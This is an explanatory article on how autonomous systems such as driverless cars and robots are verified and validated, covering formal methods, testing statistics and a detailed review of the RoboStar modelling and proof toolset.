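# Can one framework assess autonomous systems from requirements to testing?

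## What assessing an autonomous system involves

An autonomous system chooses its own actions towards a goal, with little human intervention, in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones, household robots and software agents built on language models. A welding robot on an assembly line usually isn't autonomous, because the factory controls everything the robot will meet and engineers can predict what it will do. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written on behalf of a working group of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, distinguishes automation from autonomy in this way. It adds that a system need not be particularly intelligent to count as autonomous.

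Before an autonomous system operates near people, someone must assess whether it is fit for the job. Engineers divide this task into verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation, which checks that the requirements and the system serve the real need in the real setting. For example, verification checks whether a delivery robot keeps to its speed limit, while validation should catch a limit that is too high for a pavement full of small children.

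Assessing an autonomous system starts from requirements, which state what the system must and must not do. A requirement precise enough for a tool to check is a specification. Engineers also build models, which are simplified descriptions of the system or its surroundings that they can analyse or run, and draw up a design, which sets out the actual components and how they connect. In a test, they run the system or a simulation of it and compare what happens with the requirement. Different people usually do these jobs, with different methods. A framework is an agreed way to connect their work, so that a result about a model or a component helps show whether the system meets the original requirement.

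### Stopping for a pedestrian

Leahy and colleagues use the example "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". To do this, a car has to perceive the pedestrian, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Each step has its own semantics, which define mathematically and exactly when a statement about that step is true or false.

The perception software takes in camera and radar measurements and puts out labels with positions, such as "pedestrian, 22 metres ahead". Engineers usually train it on examples using machine learning, and it makes mistakes at some rate, so the requirement becomes statistical. Engineers might ask for software that detects 99.9% of pedestrians within 25 metres, on images like those in their test set. But people carrying umbrellas may be rare in that set. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a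 workshop of some thirty researchers, gives a stranger case, in which software may detect a person pictured on the side of a moving bus and infer that a pedestrian is crossing the road.

The planning software works with discrete facts, so its requirement is a rule that it must brake whenever there is a pedestrian ahead. The planner either follows this rule or breaks it, and an engineer can hope to prove which. But "pedestrian" now means a report from the perception software rather than an actual person. If the perception software misses someone, the planner can fail to brake without breaking the rule.

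Braking is a matter of physics. If the car travels at speed v, takes time t to start braking and slows at a rate a, then it needs a clear distance of

10 feet + v·t + v²/(2a).

A car travelling at 25 miles per hour that starts braking three quarters of a second after detecting a pedestrian needs about 19 metres to stop on a dry road, if it slows by 6 metres per second every second. On a wet road that halves the braking, it needs more than 29. One team might show that the car reliably detects pedestrians at 25 metres, a second might prove that the planner always brakes, and a third might measure the brakes on a dry track. All three would pass their own checks, but on a wet road the car would still hit a pedestrian detected at 25 metres. Leahy and colleagues regard verification at any one of these levels as feasible. Connecting the levels is harder, and any claim about the whole car depends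 on it.

### The methods of checking

Formal verification means proving by mathematical means that a model or program satisfies a specification. The specification is often a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The planner's rule could look like this:

G (pedestrian → F≤0.5 brake)

G stands for "at every moment", the arrow for "if … then", and F≤0.5 for "at some moment within the next half second". The formula means that at every moment, if the perception software reports a pedestrian, then the planner commands the brakes within half a second.

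In model checking, a program searches every behaviour of a model for one that breaks the formula. If it finds one, it returns a step-by-step path from the starting state to the violation. This path, called a counterexample, is very useful for debugging. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) call the method "garbage-in, garbage-out" because its answer is only as good as the model and the formula. Models also quickly become too large for current tools to search.

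Probabilistic model checking attaches probabilities to the steps of the model and calculates how likely the system is to satisfy the formula. Suppose the perception software misses a pedestrian in one camera frame out of ten, and each miss is independent. The calculation then gives one chance in 100,000 of missing five frames in a row. Real misses are rarely independent. If the software misses a pedestrian in an odd costume in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next, so the true probability could be far higher. The method makes uncertainty explicit but does not guarantee that the model describes it correctly.

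In theorem proving, a person constructs a proof and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. This suits statements such as the braking formula, which an engineer may want to prove for every possible speed. Theorem proving requires more expertise than the other methods, and when a proof fails, the user gets no automatic counterexample and so has to work out why it failed.

Testing examines only a sample of a system's possible behaviours. In simulation-based testing, engineers run the software in an artificial world, where they can stage thousands of situations, including ones too dangerous to try with people. In physical testing, they run the real machine on a track, in a laboratory or on a road. This includes the effects of real tyres and sensor noise, but it is slow and costly. Fisher and colleagues stress that no amount of testing can establish that a bad behaviour is absent.

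A runtime monitor is software that watches the system as it runs and reports when a specification is broken. It can use the same temporal formula as the model checker, but doesn't need a complete model of the system. It reports a violation only during or after the event, so Fisher and colleagues rule it out as the safeguard for any property whose violation would be unacceptable even if detected. Detecting a problem also doesn't determine how to respond. In an example from Leahy and colleagues, a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but somebody still has to choose between braking earlier, stopping altogether and driving only in less hazardous conditions, and then verify that choice.

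These definitions carry over to AI agents with no physical body. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) applies monitors to a decision-support agent in a simulated mission with casualty records, landing zones and planned routes. Each plan, tool call, tool result and retrieved observation becomes an event in a log, and the monitors read only the resulting simulated state. One experiment replaces the scripted planner with a language model and keeps the rest of the set-up the same.

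Every method has limits, so engineers increasingly use several together. *IDDMBSE* (2026) describes tools that translate system diagrams into models with clocks for model checking, run simulation campaigns to estimate failure rates where formal models are intractable, and generate monitors for the finished system. The paper combines these methods because formal models quickly lose fidelity, testing cannot guarantee the absence of faults, and monitoring alone cannot constrain the design.

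### Why autonomy strains the usual sequence

Engineers usually write requirements for the whole system, break them down into requirements for its parts, build and test the parts, and then test the whole. This works well when they can foresee the conditions the system will face. Fisher and colleagues note that current certification often assumes that the set of hazards is finite, that engineers can identify them all beforehand, and that the set will not change during the system's life. All three assumptions are doubtful for an autonomous system in an open environment. If the system keeps learning after release, engineers cannot even be sure how it will behave.

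Leahy and colleagues trace the difficulty of assessing autonomous systems to uncertainty and context. The uncertainty is mostly a lack of knowledge. Engineers check requirements against models of the system's surroundings, but they cannot model features they do not know about. The system may also change its surroundings by acting in them.

Context covers the legal, ethical and social side of a decision. Designers of ordinary software could deal with such matters at design time and leave them out of verification. When the software makes the decisions, whether it behaves lawfully or decently depends on what it decides in particular circumstances, so somebody has to turn "behave reasonably" into requirements that a tool can check. A care robot might correctly detect that a patient needs treatment, but how to explain this to the patient and whether to involve a relative are different kinds of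 question. Much of what we expect of people in these situations has never been written down. Fisher and colleagues point out that no rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one were missing, but the designers of an autonomous aircraft have to provide for that check.

Breaking requirements down has become harder too. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a safety target of less than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. In a conventional system, engineers would work out how reliable the sensors, actuators and control system must each be to meet this target. Engineers have no settled way to do this for software that interprets scenes and plans its own actions, or to check that the derived requirements are correct and complete.

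The practical approach so far has been to limit the conditions in which a system has to work. These conditions are called its operational design domain, a term from the car industry, where they include geography, time of day, weather, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. According to Farrell and colleagues, many deployed autonomous systems are reliable only inside such limits, and the clearest successes are in closed factories and warehouses. They rightly see setting limits as often sound engineering, since a car that drives only in mapped districts is easier to assess than one that drives anywhere. But the limits have to be described, and roads are unusually orderly. Leahy and colleagues want a version of the operational design domain for settings such as private homes, which vary in quite different ways. They also note that when something goes wrong, engineers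 need to know whether the system has left its intended conditions or its model of those conditions was wrong all along. Current monitoring techniques were not built to distinguish the two.

### An earlier proposal: certify the decisions in layers

Fisher and colleagues start from certification, the process by which an independent body confirms that a system complies with regulations. They divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers, using flying as their running example.

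- The Reactions layer handles low-level control, in constant feedback with the environment, as an autopilot does.
- The Rules layer applies explicit rules of behaviour, such as the rules of the air.
- The Principles layer deals with unexpected situations in which no rule fits or the system may have to break one. Pilots call the human equivalent airmanship.

The new part is the separation of normal operation from justified rule-breaking. Suppose a drone is about to crash and can either cross a forbidden boundary into empty land or stay inside it and come down in a populated area. The rules alone would require it to stay inside, but the better course is to warn air traffic control and cross. A certifier needs some way to check that the drone would do this.

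The paper recommends using the licences that people need for the same job as a starting point for deciding what to check. Some licence requirements transfer easily, but others need a new form of examination, since software could memorise the answers to a written test without being able to apply them. For ethical choices, the paper recommends verifying the software's rules if it reasons explicitly, and otherwise observing it in scenarios designed to bring about those choices.

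The layers help most when designers have kept the rules explicit and separate from the rest of the system. They help less with a system that learns its whole behaviour from data, because it has no such separation. Model checking and theorem proving had a long record in the Rules layer by 2020, but the paper reported no known proposal for testing the Principles layer. Because the layers sort decisions, a mistake in perception can also spoil the outcome in any of them.

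### Why testing alone cannot suffice

One might hope to skip all this and simply run the system for long enough. A short calculation shows how long that would be.

Suppose that accidents happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of completing n hours without an accident is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value at which a clean record of that length would come up only 5% of the time:

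e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To support a limit of one accident per million hours, testers therefore need about three million hours without an accident. This would take one car driving day and night about 340 years, or a hundred cars almost three and a half years. A single accident raises the bound to about 4.7/n and the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

A rich company could manage that once, but rarer events take much more testing. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers in the United States, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars running nonstop about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet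 would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Aviation requirements are stricter still. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

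Driverless taxis have since covered distances of this order. Waymo, the most established operator, had reached 271 million driverless miles by September 2026 and reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This is a lot of evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count. But the miles accumulated in service, so they don't make testing a workable way to decide on release.

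The 3/n rule also rests on assumptions that are easy to forget:

- The accident rate stays constant, and testers record every accident.
- The test hours resemble the hours of later use.
- Nobody changes the system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired version has to come from a fresh run without failures.

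The taxi figures cast doubt on the second assumption. In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs reports on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. But half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and in Austin, where the company was still testing, its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. A rate measured on one mix of roads does not necessarily hold on another. As for the third assumption, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a report on tucson.com, mentions that Waymo suspended its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars operate around construction sites.

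A contributor to a December 2025 thread on the System Safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, reasonably objected that the calculation assumes nothing is known about the car except its mileage. The contributor argued that no developer would put a car on the road without abundant precautions, so the sensible question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. The same contributor conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove this way.

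Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running another t hours without failure. After three million failure-free hours, the chance of three million more is only one half. Prior knowledge can raise that probability, but it has to be very strong. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably last a million, the observer must more or less believe it already. That belief has to come from methods other than testing, and Littlewood and Strigini urge modesty about those too. A proof applies to a description of the product and its environment, and the product itself may differ from that description. A good record with earlier products plus a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, though in their analysis not dramatically more.

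### Six questions for any framework

If no single method is enough to assess an autonomous system, how the methods fit together matters a good deal. Anyone who proposes a single framework for the task should be able to answer six questions about it.

1. Does it trace requirements to tests? An engineer looking at a failed test should be able to find the requirement it bears on, and one who alters a requirement should know which tests to repeat. Regulators now ask for this sort of evidence, as Arief (2026), in *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications*, observes. Arief's open-source tool breaks requirements down, attaches acceptance criteria and links them to test results in a graph. The tool's own specification served as the trial, with 36 requirements and 449 tests, which is a much tamer subject than a car in traffic.

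2. Does it state its assumptions about the surroundings? The three teams in the pedestrian example went wrong because "on a dry road" never left the brake team's notes. Farrell and colleagues favour specifications that pair what a component assumes with what it guarantees in return.

3. Does it relate models to the real system? The difference between behaviour in a model or simulation and behaviour in the world is known as the reality gap. One of the workshop's case studies concerned a robot arm for capturing debris in orbit, with 20 requirements that engineers checked by proof and by runtime monitoring. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware on a physical testbed. The credibility of simulators is also a subject of the United Nations' 2026 rules for automated driving.

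4. Does it combine unlike evidence? A proof, a failure rate from simulation and a week on a test track do not add up in any obvious way. Farrell and colleagues ask whether anyone can put a number on the overall confidence, and whether the different methods are even checking the same property. Engineers often assemble such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

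5. Does it handle learned components? Researchers can prove some properties of trained neural networks, but using those results in a guarantee about a whole system remains an open problem. It is often unclear what to prove, since nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like. Error rates are a poor substitute, because errors differ in their consequences: mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign matters far less than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign.

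6. Does it survive change? Classical methods assume stable requirements and fixed configurations, as *A Mission Engineering Framework for Uncrewed Aerial Vehicle Design in GNSS-Denied Environments* (2026) notes, and fast-changing systems have neither. After an update, engineers need to know which results still hold and which checks to repeat. Leahy and colleagues imagine systems that would update their own verification after a change, for instance by running new simulations, and they acknowledge that somebody would then have to verify the part that does the verifying.

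## RoboStar: one design notation for proof, simulation and testing

In November 2020 a group of British universities began work on something close to the framework those six questions describe. Their project, the Verifiability Node, was part of a £33 million publicly funded programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. The University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System* page puts the Node's budget at £3 million and lists Mohammad Mousavi, Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock as its leaders. Aarhus University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability* gives a duration of 42 months, so the project was due to end around spring 2024.

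In *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) aim for a unifying framework but hold that "a single universal modelling language, verification tool or technique is not feasible or desirable". Modelling tyres requires differential equations, while modelling a planner requires discrete rules. A language rich enough for both would suit neither, and no tool could analyse it. The Node's members therefore proposed to let specialists keep their own notations, give each notation an exact mathematical meaning, and prove how the meanings relate. Results about the whole system could then be reported to each specialist in familiar terms.

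They also proposed a "verified autonomy store", similar to an app store. The store would check each component a developer submitted and publish it with its models, its proven properties, the platforms and environments it suits, and the evidence. It would check the component again whenever someone changed it or reported new field test results. Verification is expensive, so reuse would help a lot. Listing suitable environments matters just as much, because a braking component verified for dry roads is dangerous if people use it without knowing about that condition.

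The Node's plan put the store about ten years away, well after the Node's own funding would end. By 2022 the Node had produced a first set of languages for stating properties and operating conditions, mathematical foundations for relating different notations, and methods for monitoring running systems and for verifying road rules and ethical choices. Its trial systems included a firefighting drone and a robot arm that helps people to dress. The software came out as separate free tools, including HyConf, which compares physical systems with models; MCAPL, for programs that reason about goals; and ROSMonitoring, which builds runtime monitors for robots. Another tool, RoboTool, supports RoboStar, the Node's fullest example of linked notations.

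### A pod and its handle

Roboticists often sketch a robot's behaviour as a state machine, a diagram with boxes for states and arrows for the events that move the robot between them. Then they write a simulation by hand, and the code becomes the only complete account of the robot. In *RoboStar technology*, Cavalcanti, Barnett and colleagues propose making the sketch precise enough to generate the simulation and other artefacts from it. They use three languages. RoboChart describes the design of the control software as state machines, RoboSim describes a simulation, and RoboWorld records assumptions about the robot's body and surroundings in restricted English.

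The example is a small driverless pod from a British trial. Its software follows a list of map coordinates and keeps to a speed limit that depends on location. A safety driver, not the software, deals with obstacles, using a dead man's handle that can slow or stop the pod.

One component of the software turns the handle's reading, r, into a speed limit, L, between 0 (stop) and 1 (full speed). In the published pseudocode it does so as follows:

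- if r is below 100, L = 0
- if r is above 100 and below 500, L = (r − 100)/400
- otherwise, L = 1

A reading of 300 therefore gives half speed. In RoboChart, the component waits for a reading, enters one of three states according to these conditions, sets the limit, publishes it and goes back to waiting. The diagram leaves out how the handle works. It represents a reading as an event from the vehicle, and setting the speed as an operation the vehicle provides, so the same design could in principle run on a different vehicle.

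Cavalcanti and colleagues derived the diagram from the existing pod's code, which reverses the order they recommend. The example therefore shows what the notation can express and check, but is weaker evidence of how it would serve a team starting from scratch.

### What the checker proves

RoboTool translates the diagram into CSP, a mathematical language that describes a process by the events it can take part in. A trace is a sequence of such events, for example "reading 300, limit 0.5, reading 50, limit 0". To check a requirement, an engineer writes a second, simpler process that allows every acceptable trace. The design refines this specification if

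traces(design) ⊆ traces(specification),

that is, if everything the design can do is something the specification allows. A model checker named FDR searches for a trace that breaks this rule.

For the handle, Cavalcanti and colleagues require an output for every input. Their specification allows any event until a reading arrives, and then allows only a published limit. FDR confirms that the design refines this specification. However, a component that took a reading and then froze would also pass, because it would never do anything forbidden. Separate checks that the component cannot deadlock or get stuck in endless internal activity rule this out. If the component must always be able to do something, and may do nothing after a reading except publish a limit, it must be ready to publish one.

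The component passed all eight checks in the summary of results, including two which confirm that the limit stays within its minimum and maximum. But the pseudocode mishandles a reading of exactly 100, which is neither below 100 nor above it and so falls through to the last line, which gives full speed. A reading of 99 stops the pod, and one of 101 limits it to 0.25% of full speed. The RoboChart diagram copies the conditions faithfully, so it has the same error. None of the eight properties rules this out, because full speed is a permitted output. A ninth property, that a lower reading must never give a higher limit, would have caught it. The tools worked as intended, and the fault was in the choice of properties, which people still have to make.

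The checks also cover less than the real range of readings. FDR cannot handle real numbers, so the modellers replaced them with the whole numbers from −2 to 2 and set the ends of the handle's range at −1 and 1. This leaves only 0 to represent every position between fully released and fully pressed. Even so, checking this one small component in the timed model meant searching about 1.2 million states. The published summary marks every state of the component as reachable, but a detailed report marks the state for intermediate readings as unreachable. If the detailed report is right, the timed checks cover only the two ends of the handle's travel and miss ordinary driving.

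### One diagram, several translations

RoboTool also produces a version of the CSP model with a clock, in which an event called *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time. A trace might then be "reading 50, tock, tock, limit 0", and a deadline becomes a limit on the number of tocks between two events. Another translation produces input for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, for designs in which the robot makes random choices or its parts fail at some rate. For models that are too large for a model checker or that contain real numbers, a third option is Isabelle, a proof assistant.

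All of this is useful only if the tools analyse the same design. Cavalcanti and colleagues note that a toolset would not be much help if two deadlock checks could give different answers. They therefore treat the CSP model with the clock as the definitive meaning of a RoboChart diagram and want to justify every other translation against it.

The mathematics for doing so is Unifying Theories of Programming (UTP), which the computer scientists Tony Hoare and He Jifeng set out in a 1998 book. UTP treats requirements, designs and programs all as logical statements about what someone could observe. If L′ is the speed limit after the handle component has run, then for a reading r between 100 and 500, the design amounts to the statement L′ = (r − 100)/400. A requirement might be 0 ≤ L′ ≤ 1. The first statement implies the second, so the design refines the requirement. In UTP, refinement means implication,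 whatever the notation.

A robot interacts with the world while it runs, so describing its state before and after a run is not enough. The theory for such systems adds variables for the events that have occurred, the events the system is currently refusing, whether it is waiting for something, and whether it started and finished properly. A theory with time adds a clock. Since all these theories share one logic, a mathematician can define a map from one to another and prove which results carry over. For example, deleting the tocks from a timed trace leaves an untimed one. If every timed trace of the pod's design is also a trace of the untimed design once its tocks are deleted, then a proof in the untimed model that two events never happen in the wrong order also holds in the timed model. The Node wrote its formal meanings in Isabelle/UTP, an existing framework that builds UTP into Isabelle,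 so that a computer can check such arguments.

In 2021, Cavalcanti and colleagues described consistency between the probabilistic and timed meanings as ongoing work. An engineer who wants to claim that the pod stops within half a second with probability 0.999 needs both meanings at once. Until their consistency is established, a probability from PRISM and a deadline from FDR are results about two models that come from the same diagram and presumably agree. The group's more recent work on safety-case evidence does not settle whether they do, because it takes the formal meanings as given and assigns each requirement to a single tool.

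### From instant reactions to sampled ones

A RoboChart design reacts to an event the moment it occurs. A simulation works in cycles. In each cycle it reads the inputs, processes them, writes the outputs and then moves its clock forward. RoboSim uses much the same diagrams as RoboChart but arranges the behaviour into these cycles. RoboTool can generate a RoboSim model from a RoboChart one.

Suppose the cycle lasts 100 milliseconds and the driver lets go of the handle at 130. The design sets the limit to zero at 130, but the simulation does not register the release until 200. If the driver grips again at 170, the design publishes two new limits, while the simulation can process the event only once per cycle. The two models agree only if no event falls between samples, and Cavalcanti and colleagues state this as a condition of their guarantee. Under that condition, every property proved of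 the design, including deadlines, also holds for the generated simulation.

The guarantee is useful because it rules out coding mistakes in the simulation. If the simulated pod misbehaves, the fault lies in the design or in the model of the vehicle, so nobody has to search the simulation code for it. But the guarantee doesn't directly cover events that happen between samples, such as a sudden action by a frightened driver. In the example, a reaction can come up to 100 milliseconds late, and a pod moving at 5 metres per second travels another half a metre in that time. A shorter cycle reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

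Some designs don't fit into cycles. For example, if a design calls the same operation twice and both calls are urgent, no simulation can reproduce it, because an operation can run only once per cycle. RoboTool detects such designs by combining the design with the rules of simulation and checking whether the combination deadlocks. The handle component passes this check, as expected, since its model came from code that already ran in cycles.

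A simulation also needs a physical body for the software to control. RoboSim describes the body using blocks for rigid parts, joints, sensors and motors, with equations attached. For example, the pod's handle is modelled as a sensor on a spring that takes in a force and outputs a voltage. A separate mapping connects the body to the software by defining, for instance, how a call to set the speed drives the motors. The generated code runs in CoppeliaSim, a commercial robot simulator with its own physics engine. The guarantee of consistency covers only the control software, so an inaccurate tyre model in the physics engine would go unnoticed. RoboStar has since extended its work on physical modelling, and its news page reports a 2025 conference presentation on physical models that support both automatic simulation and mathematical reasoning about the complete robot.

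### Assumptions in restricted English

A simulation needs one particular vehicle on one particular street, but a design should work in many places, so it needs a statement of the conditions under which it works. Cavalcanti and colleagues observe that roboticists rarely write these conditions down. The brake team in the pedestrian example was quite typical, in that its dry track never appeared in anyone else's documents.

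RoboWorld is a language for stating such assumptions. The sentences for the pod include "The gradient of the ground is 0" and "Some of the locations contain an obstacle." Others define how the software's events and operations correspond to the world. For example, when the software calls the operation to set a speed of x, the robot's speed becomes x kilometres per hour. The grammar allows only certain kinds of sentence, so RoboTool can translate each one into CSP and combine it with the design. The result represents the surroundings as a grid of locations, with separate processes for the robot's movement and for the objects around it.

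Writing assumptions as RoboWorld sentences lets engineers challenge them. If a sentence says the ground is flat, an engineer can point out that the town has hills. An engineer can also ask how long the change in the speed sentence takes, since it doesn't mention a delay, and a delay could be the main problem on a wet road. But RoboWorld records only the assumptions that people think of. The pod's published sentences don't mention grip or weather, and no tool will detect the omission.

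### Tests that come from the model

Neither proofs about the design nor simulation runs cover the real machine, so engineers still have to test it. RoboStar can generate the tests by planting mistakes in the RoboChart model. A tool makes a small change to the diagram, such as replacing zero with full speed when the reading is low. FDR then checks whether the altered model refines the original. If it doesn't, FDR returns a trace that the altered model allows and the original forbids, in this case "reading 50, limit 1". The resulting test gives the pod a reading of 50 and fails it if it publishes a limit of 1. Each test targets a mistake that a programmer might plausibly make and can be traced back to the part of the diagram it came from.

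Tests generated from a model also inherit its errors. One natural change to the model, from "below 100" to "100 or below", would repair the gap in the pod's design. The generator cannot distinguish this repair from a fault, so it would produce a test that fails any pod that sensibly stops at a reading of exactly 100.

Tests are also harder to run on the street than in a simulator. In a simulation, engineers control the robot and everything around it and can see every variable. On a real vehicle, they control little more than its starting state and see only part of what happens. They could add software to record more, but it may change the timing, so they would be testing a slightly different program. When they wrote their paper, Cavalcanti and colleagues planned to convert simulation tests into tests for the physical robot and link each pair. If the pod then failed a test on the street that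 it had passed in simulation, comparing the two tests would show where the simulation differs from the real world.

### How close is close enough?

Refinement is too strict a standard for a physical machine. If the model sets the limit to zero at exactly 2 seconds and the pod does so 80 milliseconds later, the pod has broken the rule. If the pod's voltage settles at 0.03 where the model has 0, it has broken it again. Engineers who test physical systems against models therefore allow a tolerance in time, τ, and a tolerance in value, ε. Given the same inputs, the system conforms to the model if

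- for every moment t in the recording there is a moment s in the model's output with |t − s| ≤ τ, and the two values differ by at most ε
- the same holds the other way round, for every moment in the model's output.

In this example, τ is 0.1 seconds and ε is 0.05. The driver lets go of the handle, and the model's speed limit drops from 1 to 0 at 2.00 seconds. The pod's recorded limit stays at 0.98 until 2.08 seconds and then drops to 0.03. At 2.05 seconds, the model's limit is 0 and the recorded limit is 0.98. The recorded value still has a match because the model's limit was 1 at 1.99 seconds, which is 0.06 seconds earlier and 0.02 higher. Every other moment also has a match, so the pod conforms. If the pod's limit had dropped at 2.15 seconds instead, the pod would have failed, because the model's 0 at 2.00 seconds would have had no match within 0.1 seconds.

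Properties proved of the model hold in a weaker form for a conforming system. If the model guarantees a limit of 0 within 0.5 seconds of the driver letting go, the pod guarantees a limit of at most 0.05 within 0.6 seconds. An engineer can then ask whether that is still safe, which is a better question than whether the model is "realistic". This notion of conformance can also handle the simulation's sampling delay, provided that τ is at least one cycle and the inputs don't change so fast that the simulation misses one.

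Testers establish conformance one recording at a time, which is the weak point. A hundred matching recordings make it plausible that the next one will match, but they are only a sample and can't prove it. The tolerances τ and ε also matter. If they are large enough, almost any machine conforms to any model, and the guarantee that carries over is worthless.

### Neural-network controllers

The pod follows explicit rules, but robots increasingly use neural networks for part of their control. *Verifying System-Level Properties of Neural-Network Robotic Controllers* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 2024) extends RoboChart so that a network can replace one of its state machines. Existing tools can prove properties of a network in isolation, such as the range of its outputs, and the extension is meant to support proofs about the whole control program that contains the network.

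In CSP, each neuron becomes a small process that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes on the result, or zero if the result is negative. One example is a controller that keeps a robot's speed steady on a slope. It takes a gradient signal x between 0 and 1 volts and sends 5x + 1 volts to the motor, so a signal of 0.4 volts gives 3 volts.

A trained network will not reproduce a conventional controller exactly, so Attala and colleagues again use conformance, but with a tolerance in value only. The network conforms if, for each of its traces, the conventional controller has a trace with the same inputs in the same order and outputs that differ by at most ε. For example, if the conventional controller outputs 3 volts for an input of 0.4 and ε is 0.1 volts, the network may output anything from 2.9 to 3.1 volts. When ε is zero, the definition reduces to ordinary refinement.

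To prove conformance for every input, they turn it into questions of the form "is there an input in this range for which the output is out of bounds?" and pass these to Marabou, a verification program for neural networks. They prove the rest in Isabelle. Their example is a controller that balances an inverted pendulum, much as a Segway balances its rider. The proof gives a worst-case bound on how far the network's output can differ from the conventional controller's. Unlike the evidence from recordings, this bound also covers untested inputs.

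The method covers only networks that have finished training and keep no memory from one cycle to the next. Signals must flow in one direction through the layers, with every neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer. Neurons must either set negative values to zero or leave values unchanged. These limits exclude networks that keep learning in use and most networks that interpret camera images. The method also needs a conventional controller or a precise contract to compare the network with, and neither exists for recognising pedestrians. Attala and colleagues list timed and probabilistic models with neural networks as future work.

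### Evidence for a safety case

Whoever approves a robot will want a safety case that uses the proofs as evidence. Engineers usually keep it as a separate document and paste in results by hand, so the results go out of date without warning when the software changes. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automate most of the steps from requirement to evidence in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*.

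An engineer first rewrites the requirement by filling in one of nine templates in Kapture, a commercial requirements tool. For a robot that searches for dangerous gas, "If a dangerous gas is detected, the robot shall flag to report the detection" becomes "When sys::stop.in occurs, sys::flag.out shall also be seen." A generator turns this into a formal statement for FDR, PRISM or Isabelle. RoboTool runs the check, and a final program puts the result in the right place in the safety case, replacing any older result. Each requirement links back to the claim it came from and forward to the claim its evidence supports.

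The templates hide some intricate mathematics. For a deadline, the generated specification allows only a fixed number of clock ticks between the triggering event and the required event. A design that misses the deadline allows a further tick, which produces a trace that the specification forbids, so the design fails the check. Few robotics engineers could write this specification correctly in CSP. For requirements that already had hand-written versions from earlier work, the generated versions gave the same verdicts. FRET, NASA's tool for structured requirements, is not limited to robotics and handles more kinds of statement about time, but it does not produce refinement checks like these or place the results in a safety case.

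The rewriting can also lose part of the meaning. In the gas example, the event *stop* stands for the detection of a dangerous gas, so the requirement does not cover a failed sensor. Because FDR compares only traces, it checks a weaker statement than the English one, namely that after a stop event nothing except further stop events may happen before the flag. A robot that detects gas and then freezes without dropping its flag would pass. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their templates of this type do not force the required event to happen, and they plan to add stronger forms of refinement. Until then, readers of the safety case need to know that "shall also be seen", as checked, does not guarantee that the robot drops its flag.

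They tried the method on four robots:

| Robot | States and transitions in the diagrams | What the tools checked | Automated processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail delivery robot | 8 and 11 | Three battery requirements, with PRISM | 0.10 s |
| Painting robot | 7 and 10 | Four requirements on its high-voltage controller, with FDR | 0.36 s |
| Underwater vehicle | 5 and 18 | Freedom from deadlock in its safety monitor, with Isabelle | 0.67 s |
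| Robot that unscrews laptop screens | 25 and 35 | Four requirements on how it adapts to new screws, with FDR | 0.18 s |

The robots pose different problems. The painting robot charges its paint with high voltage, and a spark could start a fire, so its controller has to set the voltage to zero when the main power fails. The underwater vehicle's monitor involves real numbers, so FDR can't check it, and a framework therefore needs more than one tool.

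The last column of the table gives the time taken to generate the formal statements and file the evidence, excluding the checks themselves. It is always under 0.7 seconds. For the mail robot, PRISM had to search 643,972 states, although the diagrams contain only eight. One requirement took five and a half minutes to check because each of eight offices needed a separate check of about 40 seconds.

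The column also leaves out people's time. Yan and colleagues estimate that filling in a template takes 5 to 10 minutes per requirement, and the engineer has to know the structure of the model to do it. Writing the formal statement by hand would take 3 to 10 minutes, plus another minute or two to update the safety case. An expert therefore saves little or no time at first. The method helps engineers who could not write the statements themselves, and anyone who has to repeat the checks after a design change. If the requirements stay the same, repeating the checks takes hardly any human work. Yan and colleagues suggest that a robot that adapts its own software could use the method to check a change before adopting it, though it would have to wait five and a half minutes for one requirement.

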